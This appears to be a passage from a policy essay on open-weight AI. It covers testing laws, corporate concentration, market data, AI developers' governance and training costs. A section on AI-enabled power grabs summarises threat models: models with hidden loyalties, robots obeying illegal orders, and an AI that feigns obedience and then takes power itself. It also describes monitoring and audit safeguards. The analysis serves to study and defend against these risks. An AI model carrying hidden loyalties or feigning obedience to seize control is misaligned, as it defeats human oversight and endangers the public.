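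The other side also has interests, and not only in selling chips and cloud services. Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese competition could bring prices down. Knowing how a company earns its money helps predict what it will say about open weights, but not whether a particular model can assist in making a virus.

OpenAI's warnings about open models can be mistaken for opposition to them. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but in the same article an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. The company's most specific warning was about distillation. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing",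 and within days OpenAI had signed the industry letter.

In September OpenAI asked for testing to be required by law. Writing for the company, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open*. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the request included common test protocols, independent assessment, and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. This is consistent with the letter, which also favours rigorous evaluation. OpenAI has shifted its emphasis between risks and access, but it did not campaign for a ban and then reverse itself.

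Companies that support testing may still want different laws. Axios reported that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

### A veto for the state

A government with the power to block the release of unsafe models could also use it to block models it dislikes. In September 2026, negotiators in the US Senate were drafting a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety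 talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Supporters of a testing law can answer that the state already has something close to a veto, with fewer rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with officials beforehand. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would at least require the government to give reasons.

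The voluntary reviews that the Trump administration set up that summer offer little of this. Developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that the framework did not clearly define a "state-of-the-art" model or a national security risk. Various officials would conduct the reviews, rather than a single responsible agency. In Bovens's terms, the developer explains itself to the government, which explains itself to nobody outside. The arrangement also gives officials an early look at the strongest models, which is a form of the unequal access that Howard feared.

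The framework excluded open-weight models, although *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that officials were considering adding them. The exclusion is odd on Amodei's reasoning, because it limits testing to models that developers can still correct after release. But it also spares open developers a review whose criteria they cannot read.

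A better design is possible. On 19 November three members of the House of Representatives outlined a bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would include outside checks on developers' work, civil penalties, and emergency powers for "serious and immediate danger". The outline also promises developers due process. But people who would have used a blocked model have a stake in the decision too, and a company's right of appeal protects them only if the company chooses to appeal.

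## The view that open weights leave corporate power where it is

Another group of critics doubts that control over model weights was ever the main source of the industry's power. Supporters of open release and of testing both assume that publishing weights takes a good deal of control away from the developer, but these critics point to the other things an AI business needs: chips, data centres, data, capital and a route to customers. A few companies own most of these, and publishing a model doesn't change that.

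### What a download leaves out

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the academic case in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024. They accept that openness has benefits, because it lets outsiders examine, reuse and build on a model. But they argue that openness alone does not change the concentration of power, and go through the parts of a large AI system to show why.

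Companies use the word "open" for anything from a restricted download like Llama to EleutherAI's releases, which include code and training data.

Most developers keep their training data private, and this has changed little since 2024. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

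Open models also depend on people who label examples, rate answers and screen out disturbing material, often for low pay. These workers gain no say over the system when a company publishes its weights.

Developers build models with frameworks, libraries of ready-made code. Two of the best known are PyTorch, which came from Meta, and TensorFlow, which came from Google. Anyone can use them for free, but the companies benefit because outsiders' work fits their systems and new recruits already know their tools.

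Compute is the hardest part for outsiders to supply. The chips come mostly from Nvidia and rely on its proprietary software. Even running a large open model can take more compute than a small organisation has. Stanford HAI's *Open-weight models aren't enough* gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes, and it takes eighteen H100 chips just to hold them in memory.

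Smaller models are much easier to run. On one widely used index of capability, Mozilla put the best model that fits on a single server ten points below the top, and the best for a single chip 23 points below. A university that can accept that gap does not need a large cloud provider. The argument about compute is therefore much stronger for training models than for using them.

Krikorian, who supports open weights, argues that as models become cheap and interchangeable, power is moving to the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. He says the big laboratories are quietly keeping the harness under their own control, and compares their customers to farmers who bought their tractors outright while the manufacturer kept control of the software.

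### AI Now and the two July letters

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, applied a similar analysis to the whole market in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). West co-wrote the report and Whittaker contributed to it, so it extends the Nature argument more than it independently confirms it. *Artificial Power* says that in early 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection looked like challengers to the established companies. Two years later, it counted the main players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and two companies that the giants had funded, OpenAI (Microsoft) and Anthropic (Amazon and Google).

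The evidence that Brennan and colleagues give about distribution comes from the American government's case against Google's search monopoly. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues conclude that AI start-ups cannot grow or reach customers without Big Tech's infrastructure. That goes too far, since a company can want a popular browser without needing one to survive. Their list of main players is also entirely American, although the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 five months before they published.

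The report's financial forecast has held up less well. It called AI a bubble and said that no profitable use was on the horizon. By December 2025, *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies had spent $37 billion on generative AI that year. This revenue does not show that AI is profitable, but if AI Now underestimated how much money AI would bring in, its worry about AI companies' power becomes more serious.

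The report's most important point for open weights is that "AI is predominantly used on us, not by us". Whether a model is open or closed, an employer or immigration agency that uses it gains power over people who often do not know about the system and cannot contest its decisions.

The essayist Tim Scott, writing for the news site Truthout in September 2026, used this argument to interpret the two July letters. The industry letter asked for wider use of open weights. The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for tools to pace automated AI development. It warned that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition would make it hard for any of them to hold back. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among its signatories, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic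 endorsed it.

Scott argues that the two letters, which seem to ask for opposite things, together lead to a two-tier industry. Open models spread through businesses and government agencies, which then need data centres to run them. The strongest models stay with a few companies, whose expertise governments need to define the dangers and write the rules. This does not require a conspiracy, because one company can profit both from selling services widely and from controlling the strongest models. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the industry letter, while some of their employees signed the other.

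This explains well why a company might like both letters. It is less convincing as a criticism of the employees, because a real slowdown would restrict their own employers first. Scott accepts that many of the employees are sincere and that restraint may be necessary. A better objection is that the appeal does not specify who would decide when to slow down, what would trigger the decision, or who would oversee the companies. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the arrangement would make the companies accountable or give them a larger role in regulating themselves.

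Scott grants that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some independence, but he thinks open weights can expand surveillance by governments and corporations that already hold the records. He does not side with closed developers either.

### Why a company gives a model away

A company that publishes a model can earn money from whatever customers need alongside it. Suppose a business has $100 a month for AI and pays $60 for access to a model and $40 for servers. If an equally good model is free, the business can spend the whole $100 on servers. Economists call two products complements when people buy more of one because the other gets cheaper. IBM used this logic around 2000, when it invested heavily in the free operating system Linux and sold the hardware and services that went with it.

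Publishing a model can also set the standard that others build on. Developers write tools for the popular model, learn its quirks and become reluctant to switch. *Asserting American leadership in open source AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that whoever supplies the infrastructure can influence the technology's direction and the norms built into it. The firm was worried about China, home of Alibaba, whose Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face. Alibaba also sells cloud services, so every developer who learns to use Qwen is a potential customer.

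A company can also hurt its rivals by releasing a free model. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away, but a company that depends on selling access to models must then offer something better or cut its price. Customers benefit whatever Meta's motives are.

According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its list prices in August 2026, multiplying the price of output by between 2.3 and 4.6. Because the weights are public, other companies can host the same model and charge less than DeepSeek. Customers of a closed model have no such protection. Critics tend to overlook this loss of power for the developer of an open model.

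### What the market figures measure

Closed developers are losing a lot of traffic to open-weight models, which would not happen if open weights changed nothing. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. A year earlier, it handled 5.4 trillion a week.

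Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 53%, to six leading Chinese models. This is only a rough guide to the open-weight share, because Chinese models are not necessarily open. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reported that open-weight models handled 56% of August tokens at Vercel, which runs a similar gateway. This was their first majority there.

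The average price of a million paid tokens also fell, from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's study. OpenRouter attributed 28% of the fall to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to reusing stored input, which does not depend on open weights. Open models are not always much cheaper. On 1 September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of its price.

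The best-known figure on the other side is that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together account for 88% of American companies' use of models through APIs. It comes from the December 2025 study by Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. They asked about 500 decision-makers at US enterprises what share of their work used each model, and weighted the answers by business size to approximate spending. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* describes another survey, in which OpenAI had about 56% of spending. The investors disagree about which company leads, but both found a market with very few large sellers.

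These figures are compatible because OpenRouter counts tokens, whereas Menlo estimates spending. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25. If a company buys nine million tokens from DeepSeek and one million from Anthropic at those prices, DeepSeek handles 90% of the text and Anthropic gets 91% of the money. Agents distort the token count further because they repeatedly resend the same files and instructions. In November they accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but 54% of its customers' spending.

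The customers also differ. OpenRouter attracts many independent developers, who can change models in an afternoon, while Menlo surveyed established companies with contracts and compliance departments. OpenRouter's data leave out companies that buy directly from a developer or run a model on their own machines. Menlo's estimate is also a year old, and Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) found more companies looking beyond American models by August 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) still uses the 88% figure to argue that customers need open models. It was written by an employee of the AI company Reflection, which signed the industry letter.

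These figures don't show who owns the computers that run the models. Airbnb, for example, told CNBC that it uses Chinese open-weight models only to a limited extent and only through certified providers in the United States. It can change its model supplier more easily than before, but it still rents the computers. The evidence suggests that open weights have weakened the companies that sell access to models but have done little to the companies that own the data centres. The critics' claim that corporate power stays where it is therefore describes the data centre owners quite well but is overstated for the model sellers.

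### Public compute, competition law and a research commons

If infrastructure is the source of power, one remedy is for the public to own some. *Public AI* (2025), a white paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposes publicly accountable AI systems and open access to critical infrastructure. Switzerland has shown that this is possible on a modest scale. According to Mozilla, a consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

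Some of the critics distrust this remedy. The AI Now Institute sees how taxpayer funding for "public-interest AI" benefits technology companies, but doesn't see how it benefits everyone else. Scott objects that public money often builds markets for private products, and public data centres do usually buy their chips from Nvidia. A government that controls access to the machines might also refuse its opponents. Published rules and an independent body to allocate time would reduce that danger, although a government inclined to abuse the system could abolish them.

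Brennan and colleagues put more hope in competition law, which can force a company to sell part of its business or stop favouring its own products. In June 2025 they counted the American cases against Google and Meta as major wins. But in September the judge in the search case declined to order Google to sell Chrome, though he did require it to share some search data with competitors. In November another judge ruled in Meta's favour. These cases take years, and courts generally punish illegal conduct rather than size. Selling Chrome to OpenAI would also have strengthened one of the companies on AI Now's list.

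Konwinski, a co-founder of the data and AI software company Databricks, makes a less confrontational proposal in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He suggests a research commons, a shared institution with public and philanthropic money, large amounts of compute and access to the best models, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions and concedes that a commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. He hopes scarcity would push it towards ideas they have overlooked. That might produce good science, but it would not give the public a rival to those laboratories.

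Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, have a more modest aim that seems easier to achieve. They want a compromise between secrecy and unrestricted release, in which institutions let trusted researchers study the inside of private models under rules that the companies do not control. At present a company can choose its outside testers, limit what they study and end their access. The institutions would also train people to advise governments, which now get much of their expertise from the companies they are trying to regulate. In Bovens's terms, the institutions would help a forum ask better questions, though a regulator or court would still have to impose consequences.

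Asawa and Gonzalez raise the most awkward objection to their own proposal, that several frontier laboratories began with similar public-spirited aims and changed their structure when they needed more money. They propose in response permanent backing from governments, philanthropists and industry. Industry money would bring back some of the dependence they want to avoid, and a legislature can cut a budget that its predecessor called permanent. An endowment would be safer, but someone would have to provide it before the institution had proved its worth.

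## The view that AI could let a small group rule without wide support

Anyone who runs a state or a large company needs many people to carry out decisions. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. These people can strike, resign, leak documents or refuse orders. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators depend on other people's cooperation, and that advanced AI could end that dependence.

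The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. In April 2025 Forethought considered this far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years. A system that does exactly what one person wants is enough to create the danger, without any AI disobeying people.

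There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they almost never happen in mature democracies. According to Forethought, this is because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Robots would not have this loyalty unless somebody trained them to have it. A plotter would also not need the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units stayed out.

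Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that rulers have needed both an inner coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could depose them, and a wider population that works and fights. AI could remove these dependencies at different times. For example, a president with obedient drones might no longer fear the generals but still need the workers.

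### Staff who cannot refuse

A developer decides during training whose instructions a model should put first. Forethought calls a system "singularly loyal" if it serves one person or a small group. Leaders may want such systems simply because obedient staff are convenient, and they often have the authority to ask for them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists during a stand-off with a rival power that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

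No simple rule prevents a coup by a robot army. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and a robot army that sided with either would settle the dispute. Armies now expect human operators to judge whether an order is legal, and officers may reasonably object to machines that can overrule them. Forethought's more practical suggestion is to divide command so that nobody can direct enough machines to stage a coup without other officers' consent.

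A leader may not need a coup. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI, a tax authority could check every return from the opposition's donors and ignore those from the ruling party's donors. The officials who would once have objected or told a journalist would no longer be doing the work. This seems the most likely form of the danger because it requires no robots or single dramatic act, and it extends surveillance that governments already carry out.

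Forethought also considers hidden loyalties, where a model appears to serve its users but favours someone else. In 2025 it thought a developer's staff would probably notice an attempt to build such a model, but that such attempts would become easier to hide as AI took over the work of making new models.

### A lead of a few months

Forethought expects access to the strongest models to narrow. Rising costs could force some companies out of the market, a government could merge the rest into one national project, and the first company to automate AI research could move far ahead of its rivals. Access could narrow inside a company too. A chief executive could demand a version of the model without restrictions or monitoring, and as AI replaces researchers, fewer employees need the best models for their work.

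Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and this delay matters more if progress speeds up. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed, and whoever held it could have hacking tools that nobody else had prepared for.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that Anthropic's core strategy is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if this strategy fails. It is much less certain whether success would give one company a lasting lead. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback loop of AI improving AI might be weak or die out, which would let other companies catch up.

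### Money and information

Governments funded by oil or minerals are often less accountable to their citizens than governments that depend on taxing them. Political scientists call this part of the "resource curse", and Forethought thinks AI could have a similar effect. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its leaders would have less financial reason to keep everybody else healthy, educated and content. Strikes would also lose their force, because strikers would have no valuable labour to withhold.

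This argument is about rulers' motives, and institutions can stop rulers from acting on them. Norway, for example, exports a lot of oil and has remained a democracy. 80,000 Hours replies that elections could continue but matter less if AI changed the economy much faster than voters could respond. The change in motives would probably be too slow to put a small group in power by itself, but it would make that group harder to remove.

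Open weights do little about it. Stead and Hobbs describe a scenario in which a developer makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Data centre owners could do the same with models that other companies give away.

Control over what people learn could weaken resistance earlier. 80,000 Hours worries that people will rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, either because somebody trained them to or because nobody checked for bias. Forethought describes a similar risk in the military. Coups often succeed because everyone believes they have already succeeded, so a plotter who controlled the one AI adviser that all officers used could tell them all at once that resistance was pointless.

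80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the mechanisms and is unsure how much better AI will be than people at persuasion. Open weights help most against this mechanism. A newspaper or an opposition party can run a model that the government doesn't control and compare its answers with the official ones. A model some months behind the frontier may be good enough for this, although it may carry its developer's slant.

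### What the safeguards imply for open weights

Most of Forethought's safeguards apply inside a developer before it releases anything. A company would train its models to refuse to help anyone bypass its security or plant hidden loyalties. It would log how staff use the models, and several people would review the logs. These controls would have to bind the chief executive too, because executives have the most to gain of any insiders.

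Releasing an older model's weights does not let anyone see those logs. It also puts that model outside the rules, because anyone who downloads it can train away its refusals and need not keep records. This matters little for the risk of exclusive access, since everyone else has the same model, but it matters more for the risk of obedient AI staff. A president who wants to replace troublesome officials needs only a model that can process files competently, and if its weights are open, no supplier can refuse to provide it.

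Forethought also wants independent auditors to check for hidden loyalties, with access to a model's internals, its training data and ideally the code and records from its development. Open weights provide only part of this access, and only for the released model. Researchers can use them to practise detection methods, but auditing an earlier public model reveals little about the one now running in the laboratory.

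If a developer published a specification of how its model should behave, outsiders could object if the document placed a leader's orders above the law. Developers of closed models can publish one as easily as developers of open models. Open weights make it easier to test whether a model follows its specification, but a ministry that downloads and retrains the model has in effect written a new specification. The public would need to see that one too to have the same protection.

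The safeguard closest in spirit to open release is giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. Forethought would vary this by capability:

- Developers would share skill in strategy and general office work widely, with the public where possible.
- Hacking ability would go first to people who secure critical systems, under close monitoring.
- Developers would not share skill in weapons design widely, and several government bodies would oversee its development and use, including at private companies.

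If a capability could not be released to the public, it might be shared with legislators from every major party, auditors, allied governments and journalists. They would get the current model, whereas users of open weights have to wait. At today's pace of progress, a lag of some months leaves a government's opponents with nearly the same tools. If research sped up tenfold, the same lag would put them behind by what now takes years. Both groups would also need compute, and Forethought warns that shared access achieves less if only a few people can run the models at scale.

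Open weights reach people whom no developer or government would approve as trusted recipients. In a country without an independent legislature or auditor, a model released after a delay may be the only one the opposition can get.

### Who controls Anthropic and its rivals

Forethought recommends strong, independent boards as a check on executives. Anthropic's listing on the stock market in November 2026 made public how one leading developer has arranged this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock:

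- A company belonging to seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, holds a single share that elects a majority of the board.
- Ordinary shares, which the public can buy, divide the remaining 49.9% of the general vote.
- Business partners hold shares that normally have no vote.
- Employees other than the co-founders hold shares that vote only on certain limited matters.

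According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects the other four. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares are non-voting. Their contracts with Anthropic as suppliers and financiers can still give them influence.

Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how their share votes. If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among ordinary shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce their votes.

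Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that new supervoting shares would help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. That could let them turn down a profitable but dangerous project, or equally pursue one over everybody else's objections, since ordinary shareholders generally cannot affect any vote, according to the filing.

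The trust is the main counterweight because it chooses directors, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. But trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and act mainly through those directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Existing trustees also appoint new ones, so outsiders have no vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it can limit their power but does not have the final say.

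Founder control is more concentrated at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, than at Anthropic, where the founders have to persuade one another. Before SpaceX listed in June 2026, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that Musk would be chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82% of the votes.

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial business, so it matters a great deal who runs the foundation. Its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). When OpenAI filed to go public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).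 Distributing OpenAI's products more widely would not change who controls the company.

Voting rights determine who can remove an executive, but a board has to know about misconduct before it can act. If a chief executive can run an unreleased model without leaving a record, four independent directors may learn of it too late. Oversight therefore depends on both the share structure and the internal logs, and releasing the weights of an older model doesn't change either of them.

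### Competition, backfire and other risks

Competition might keep power spread out. Companies want to sell their best models, rivals copy good ideas, and people who already have power, including voters, courts and the press, will fight to keep it. 80,000 Hours accepts that this might be enough. Forethought replies that several strong companies can each have a chief executive with too much control, and that military competition can push armies to use systems before testing them properly. Competition seems to protect well against exclusive access to the best models while the leading companies are close in capability. It does much less to stop a government from replacing its civil service with obedient software, because any of the competitors might supply it.

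A plotter also has to trust the AI. An AI that only seemed obedient might help with the coup and then take power for itself, a possibility Forethought mentions. This risk would deter a careful plotter more than a reckless one.

Efforts to prevent a power grab might encourage one. 80,000 Hours worries that publicity could inspire ambitious people to seize power, or lead rival groups to try because each fears the others will do so first. Government oversight of AI companies might prevent a coup by a company but make one by the government easier. 80,000 Hours prefers work that would be hard to misuse for a power grab, such as audits and transparency, and advises most people for now to keep the problem in mind instead of working on it directly. Forethought proposes dividing oversight between the executive, the legislature and the courts, which helps only where those bodies are independent.

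A determined leader could remove the safeguards. Forethought answers that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came up, so even imperfect barriers would prevent some attempts. That is plausible, but nobody has evidence of how many would-be rulers are opportunists. 80,000 Hours' earlier profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, drew largely on Forethought's report, so the agreement between the two organizations is not independent support.

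Wider access to AI also carries risks. With only one developer, there would be no race between rivals, and fewer people could use AI to make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become the sole developer could be more dangerous than ordinary competition, and that regulation and technical work can also reduce these risks. Forethought would make most capabilities public but share the dangerous ones only with several vetted bodies, much like the tiered release Özcan and colleagues propose. In their strictest tier, Özcan and colleagues would have a developer withhold a model that no form of release makes safe. But Forethought sees the highest risk of a coup when only a developer's leaders can use a dangerous model, so a model too dangerous to publish most needs outsiders to monitor how the company uses it.

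## Who can build capable models

Howard thought that many organisations could afford to train a leading model, while the AI Now Institute doubted that AI start-ups could grow without Big Tech's infrastructure. Both can be partly right, because paying for one training run is much easier than continuing to produce leading models. Five American companies have the compute to train the strongest models, although not all five have leading models. A handful of Chinese developers can follow within months, and some smaller companies and public consortia can train useful models further behind. Most other organisations, including most governments, can only adapt or run what others have built.

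### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The estimate misses some owners and compares chips by their top speed on one kind of arithmetic, which is only a rough guide to how useful they are. These errors would have to be very large for the five companies to own less than half.

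Owning chips is different from training models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of what five laboratories were using in December 2025, including the compute that served their customers:

| Laboratory | Best estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
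| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the companies divide their chips among frontier models, advertising and cloud customers.

The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Other companies' language models, recommendation systems, image generators and biology research use much of the rest. Still, anyone who wants a large amount of compute will usually have to rent it from a hyperscaler or a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre and part of another from Elon Musk's xAI.

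### What a training run costs

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because, for each token, each active weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. N can be far smaller than the total number of parameters, because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts.

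Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

1. The run needs 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.
2. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it manages 40% of that, or 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 12.5 million H100-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in 52 days.
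4. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $25 million.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a model with 32 billion active parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.0 × 10^24 operations for this model, which matches Epoch's estimate and would cost about $4 million at the prices above.

Some developers spend far more. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which would cost about $700 million by the same method. But Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released about six months later, scored slightly higher on Epoch's capability index with little more than 1% of the compute. Later developers can use better methods and know which ones worked for others.

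A developer usually uses less compute for a model's final training run than for the research that precedes it. Developers first test designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and many of these tests yield no improvement. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that even MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with little compute, use much more of it for experiments than for final runs. Large runs can also become unstable and waste weeks of work. Before training Kimi K2, Moonshot developed a new training technique to prevent this instability.

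Researchers' salaries are another cost, which Epoch estimates at about $350,000 a year for a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30% in 2026. A company that wants customers must also keep buying compute after training ends; OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users.

The $25 million is therefore the cost of one training run that follows a known method without mistakes. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, enough for 2,000 such runs. Howard was right that many organisations could afford a run, but very few can afford the research needed to work out what to run.

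### How far behind open models are

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score and accounts for how hard each one is. In May 2026, Epoch put the average since January at four months, or 8 points.

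To calculate the lag, Epoch found the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule makes the lag shorter than it would be if Epoch had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, which would have given a lag of six months.

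The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch thinks this is probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gives an example. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. It scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 87% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's own private benchmark, it scored 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for Opus 4.8. The two benchmarks test different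 programming skills, so secrecy may not fully explain why GLM-5.2 trailed by more on PortBench.

Across all its tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

These figures exclude unreleased models. The blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Fable 5, a public model of similar ability, was released in June. For concerns about exclusive access inside a company, the relevant lag starts in February.

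Most measurements from autumn 2026 suggest that open models trail closed ones by more than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test published in September, and six to seven months for cyber skills in October. Mozilla found a shorter lag of about 4.4 months in September by comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. A lag of four to eight months fits nearly all of this evidence, and the upper half of that range seems more likely for work unlike the public benchmarks.

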